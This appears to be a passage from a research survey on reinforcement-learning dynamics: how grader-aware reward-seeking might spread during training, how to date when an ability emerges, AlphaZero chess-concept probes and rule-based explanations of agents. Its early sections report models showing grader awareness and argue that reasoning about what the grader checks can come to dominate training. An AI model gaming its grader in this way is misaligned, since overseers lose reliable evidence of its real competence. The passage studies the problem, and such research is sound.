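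Measuring internal activity is another way around the problem. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that it was using the representation.

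### Why reward-seeking might spread

A behaviour that earns extra reward should become more common during RL, but how fast depends on how common it is already. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this with an equation adapted from population genetics. Suppose a share π of a model's answers show some behaviour and earn g standard deviations more reward than the rest. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg. Each kind of answer pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its share times its advantage. The log-odds L of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

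dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning.

When π is small, growth is very slow. If g stays fixed, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer". The Beam researchers found that how common a behaviour was before RL helped predict how common it was later, and that adding its reward advantage made the predictions more accurate.

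*Physics of RL*, an online essay, applies similar mathematics to reward-seeking. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In the first, the model reasons about how to get reward. In the second, it relies on a "local" skill suited to that environment. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, and s and l are the average rewards of the two kinds, the overall average is ps + (1 − p)l. Following the gradient of this average changes the log-odds of p in proportion to

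p(1 − p)(s − l)

Reward-seeking therefore spreads as long as it earns more than the local skill. Under the model's assumptions, each skill improves faster the more the agent uses it, and both can eventually reach the same maximum. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and the local skill doesn't catch up quickly enough. It can also win without a head start if it improves much faster.

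With many environments, the outcome depends on how well skills transfer between them. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments. A skill that works in only one environment gets practiced in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to at most 100. A strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader checks, can benefit from all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

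In the essay's simulations, a large enough variety of environments could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor. This result depends on reward-seeking having an average advantage in skill and transferring at least as well as local skills do.

The author calls several of the essay's assumptions unrealistic. Real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into two kinds, and getting better at a task by local means probably helps a reward-seeker too. The author expects that accounting for the second point would make reward-seeking more likely. One commenter objected that the essay's model ignores the work a skill requires, although a language model might not reason about the grader if that only added work to what it could already do. The commenter also pointed out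 that arithmetic generalises well without being reward-seeking. The argument applies to widely useful strategies in general, so it needs a separate reason to expect reward-seeking to be among those that training favours.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers report testing it on several RL pipelines. They argue that such measurements can be used to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

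*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The o3 results can't settle this, because that run had no narrower version for comparison. Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments of similar difficulty until their rewards stop rising, and then giving each copy the contrastive-belief test. If the theory is right and reward-seeking is one of the strategies that transfer well, the gap in favour of the grader should grow with the number of environments. If the gap does not grow, researchers could then check whether practice at reasoning about the grader in one environment improves performance in another.

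## Deciding when an ability has appeared

The o3 experiments tested too few checkpoints to show when the change they found occurred. To determine when an ability appeared, a researcher has to choose what to measure, what threshold it must reach, and which checkpoints to test. Different choices can give very different dates for the same training run.

### A steady gain can look sudden

Suppose an agent's probability p of getting a single step right rises almost evenly over five checkpoints. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the attempt, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

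| Iteration | Success per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 30,000 | 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 40,000 | 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Success on the 20-step task rises by about 3 percentage points between the first two checkpoints and by 46 between the last two, although the agent's success rate on each individual step rises by about the same amount in both intervals. If an ability counts as having appeared at 50% success, it appears between 20,000 and 30,000 iterations on the 5-step task and between 40,000 and 50,000 on the 20-step task. On a 100-step task, success reaches only 37%, so the ability does not appear by the last checkpoint.

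Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of finishing the whole task (s = 0.5), an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time can manage about 34 steps, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage 69. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the same progress can therefore appear as an error rate levelling off near zero or as exponential growth in task length.

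Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running sum and gave them all the numbers and instructions they needed. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Its accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because seeing its own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. An agent that can correct its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. The formula is probably more accurate in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

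If a reinforcement learning agent earns reward only for finishing the 20-step task, about 12 attempts in 1,000 earn reward at the first checkpoint and about 820 at the last. The agent gets far more useful feedback once it starts to succeed, so its success rate on each step may then rise faster. A sudden rise in reward could therefore come partly from faster learning and partly from multiplying success rates across 20 steps.

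### The debate over sudden abilities

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to challenge reports that language models suddenly gain abilities at a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

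"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, and the sudden jumps in accuracy became smooth improvements. Larger test sets also helped, because they can detect low success rates that small ones miss. An agent with a 1% success rate on a 20-step task would fail all of 50 test episodes more than half the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that it had no ability.

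Several replies argued that some jumps remain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on multiple-choice exams and found a tipping point even when it scored the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary.

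*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. The score divides the total gain by the median step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gain is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is below the threshold for a sudden ability, even though the last step is 70 points.

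More recently, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied differences between seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks to add numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score.

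Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the network, not the amount of training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed models through training, using Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It covered five model sizes, with ten random seeds for each. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never made it.

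A continuous measure can still make a change look more sudden than it is. If the log-odds of the right answer rise evenly from −6 to 6, its probability goes from 0.2% to 99.8%, and about three quarters of that rise comes in the middle third. But Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This reproduced most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflected a change inside the network, at least for these elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

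None of these studies used reinforcement learning, but their methods apply there too. A researcher who finds a jump in task success can also plot success per step, then look for an internal change at the same point.

### Averages that hide a jump

Averaging over seeds can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose five runs each go from 0% to 100% success in a single jump, at 10,000, 14,000, 18,000, 22,000 and 26,000 iterations. The average is 20% after the first jump, 40% after the second and so on. With light smoothing, the average seems to climb gradually over 16,000 iterations.

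Plotting every run separately avoids this. A summary can give the median onset, here 18,000, and the range, 10,000 to 26,000. If a sixth run has still not acquired the ability when training stops at 30,000, it should also be included, which raises the median to 20,000. Leaving it out would make the ability seem to appear earlier and more reliably than it does.

Researchers can also line up the runs at their onsets before averaging. This can make the average show a jump that isn't real, because the largest rise in a noisy curve is partly due to chance, and lining up these rises keeps them from averaging out. Researchers can avoid the problem by using half the test episodes to find each onset and the other half to compute the average.

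The same averaging can happen within a single run when the score combines many skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth loss curve hides frequent breakthroughs on small groups of examples. Their method splits changes in loss by direction in weight space, then groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a simpler first step is to plot success separately for each type of level.

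### From checkpoints to a date

Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so if a model fails a test at step 20,000 and passes it at step 21,000, the ability appeared between those steps. Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint as their estimate, which can be wrong by up to 500 steps. When two changes happen between the same two checkpoints, as the shift and the pruning may have done in ForageWorld, we can't tell which came first.

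Saving a checkpoint often takes fewer resources than testing it, so researchers can save many and test only some. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search, testing a checkpoint near the middle of the run and then one in the earlier or later half, depending on the result. About eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints. The method is reliable only if a model never loses an ability once it has gained it. The researchers checked this for their tasks, but this would not hold for the agents in Capture the Flag that learned to follow their teammates and later stopped.

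Researchers should also choose the criterion for onset before they see the results. On the 20-step task above, a threshold of 10% puts the onset before 30,000 iterations, and a threshold of 50% puts it after 40,000. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the curve, they can pick the one that fits their theory.

Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If an agent that lacks the ability has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 independent tests. Taking the first pass as the onset would therefore usually date the ability too early. Requiring three passes in a row cuts the chance of a false onset to less than 1%.

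Change-point detection uses the whole curve and needs no threshold. The simplest version assumes that the measure stays at one level up to checkpoint τ and at another level afterwards. For each possible τ, it adds up the squared distances from the two averages:

S(τ) = Σ_{i≤τ} (y_i − ȳ_before)² + Σ_{i>τ} (y_i − ȳ_after)²

The best estimate is the τ with the smallest S. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and all dates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of each τ is roughly proportional to exp(−S(τ)/2σ²).

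In an invented example, success rates measured every 2,000 iterations from 2,000 to 16,000 are 10%, 12%, 9%, 11%, 30%, 52%, 49% and 51%. With σ = 5 percentage points, the change has a 42% probability of falling between 8,000 and 10,000 iterations and a 58% probability of falling between 10,000 and 12,000. A report should give the whole range from 8,000 to 12,000.

The method finds a best τ even when the true curve is a straight line, so researchers also need to fit a gradual rise and compare the two fits. In this example, the 30% result is about three standard deviations from both the level before the change and the level after it, which suggests a short climb rather than a single jump. The same method works for probe scores or the LLC, but the probabilities account only for measurement noise within one run. Another seed could have a very different onset.

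Researchers often keep only the checkpoint with the highest score, which biases that score upward. If 50 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and each plays 100 test episodes, the best will score about 71% on average by luck. Testing the winner again on new episodes corrects its score, but without the other checkpoints, researchers can't trace how the ability developed. A plot of the best score so far also hides any ability the agent loses, because the plotted score can never fall.

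### Dating chess knowledge in AlphaZero

The most detailed example of using probes to find when an ability appeared comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, preprint 2021, journal version 2022) followed the system's network over a million training steps of chess.

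AlphaZero has a built-in search procedure. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these to explore possible continuations, running 800 simulations per move during training. AlphaZero therefore planned from its first game, so the study shows when the network acquired its knowledge of chess, not when planning began.

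The researchers used concepts that programmers had already written as formulas. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and covered things like material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 more specific ones, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activity of the network's layers at many checkpoints. They scored the probes by

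r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The results for each concept form a map, with training time on one axis, the network's 20 layers on the other, and the probe's score at each point. McGrath and colleagues call these maps "what-when-where plots". The probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position very poorly until about 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, its score exceeded 0.75 from about the tenth layer, and the score levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Scores for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar maps.

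When an ability seems to appear can depend on which layer is probed. In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats and for the difference in material peaked in an early layer and fell sharply in later ones. The network may compute these concepts in early layers, use them and then discard them. In that case, a researcher who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never learned the concepts or had lost them.

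A probe can also score low because the network's version of a concept differs from the one being tested. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula doesn't need to account for such exchanges because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network seems to include them in its own evaluation.

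### When the concepts began to count

A concept can be readable long before it influences the network's judgement. Probes could read each player's number of pieces at every point in training, even directly from the input. To see which concepts the network's estimate of the result depended on, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model at each checkpoint:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here v̂ approximates the network's estimate, which lies between −1 and 1, and each weight w measures how strongly a concept c predicts it.

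| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| From about 16,000 | Material begins to predict the network's estimate |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | Its relative values for the pieces are close to those in chess books |

These weights are still correlations, and the researchers say their probes cannot establish what causes the network's choices. But the order agrees with the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, who compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

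The openings changed faster. An untrained network gives the 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits. By the end of training, the entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. Most of White's shift towards moving the king's pawn two squares took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of Black's four most common replies to that move rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The network also began to favour a particular second move for White, then dropped it almost as quickly.

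Different runs sometimes settled on different openings. In a chess position called the Ruy Lopez, the probability of Black's knight move in four runs was 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The average, 49%, is far from the value in any single run. Chess theorists consider that move and its main alternative about equally good, so training need not lead every run to the same choice.

When an ability appears depends on the training schedule. New versions of the network took over self-play every 1,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues expect that a different interval would change when openings emerge. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell to a tenth of its value at 100,000 steps, which may partly explain why many concepts levelled off soon afterwards.

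### Fixed tests and the agent's own experience

McGrath and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same positions, drawn from 100,000 human games. If they had used AlphaZero's own games, the positions would have changed as its play changed, which might have affected the probe scores.

A probe's score can fall between checkpoints just because the agent spends its time in different places. Suppose a probe of a maze agent is right 95% of the time in corridors and 60% at junctions, at both an early and a later checkpoint. The early checkpoint spends 90% of its time in corridors and the rest at junctions, so the probe scores 91.5%. The later one explores more and spends half its time at junctions, so the probe scores 77.5%. This drop could be mistaken for a loss of knowledge.

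Fixed tests have a weakness too, because they may leave out the situations in which a trained agent uses its new ability. Test positions taken from human games include few of the positions AlphaZero reached early in training. An agent with a hidden state has to be tested on a fixed sequence of observations. Those observations result from actions the agent might never have chosen, so its hidden state may be unlike any it had in training.

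The best approach is to do both and compare.

| Score on a fixed set | Score on the agent's own experience | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The network has changed |
| Flat | Rises | The agent now meets easier or more informative situations |
| Rises | Flat | The network has improved but now meets harder situations |

A comparison like this would also help interpret the correlation between plans and thinking time in Sokoban. Nasir and colleagues face a related problem with another measure, the number of dimensions an agent's internal activity occupies. They note that this number also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, perhaps just because the agent then sees more of the environment.

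### Actions that rules can explain

Another way to follow an agent through training is to describe its behavior with logical rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents saw and did at many checkpoints, then used software to search for a short set of if-then rules that matched the records. One rule for a warehouse robot was to move forward if it was carrying nothing and a wanted shelf was at most one square to the north.

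To measure how well the rules explain an action, the researchers used its activation rate:

activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rules implied it) / (times the agent took the action)

In the warehouse, two agents had to find the shelves marked for delivery and take them to a goal. Averaged over ten seeds, the rate for all actions rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training. The increase came mainly from the action for picking up or putting down a shelf, while the rates for moving and turning barely changed. Picking up or putting down a shelf has one clear purpose, but an agent can reach the same place by many combinations of moves and turns.

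Even at the end, the rules missed about 70% of what the agents did. The rate also counts only the actions the agents took, so a rule that always recommended loading would score 100% for that action. A rise in the rate is better evidence that an action has become predictable if the rules don't also recommend it when the agents do something else.

Whether the policies seem to settle before or after the reward again depends on the measure. The activation rate in the warehouse settled before the reward did. But when the researchers compared how often the two agents' rules recommended the same actions, the differences kept changing after the reward had levelled off.

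In a second game, the agents' own experience affected the results. An adversary tried to reach a target without knowing which of two landmarks was the target, while two other agents tried to keep it away. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero partway through training. Veronese and colleagues found that the landmarks were often nearly level with each other, and that the adversary had almost stopped moving vertically. With so few examples, the fall is weak evidence that the adversary could no longer move up or down when it needed to. To test that, researchers could place every checkpoint in the same set of positions, including some with one landmark directly above the other.
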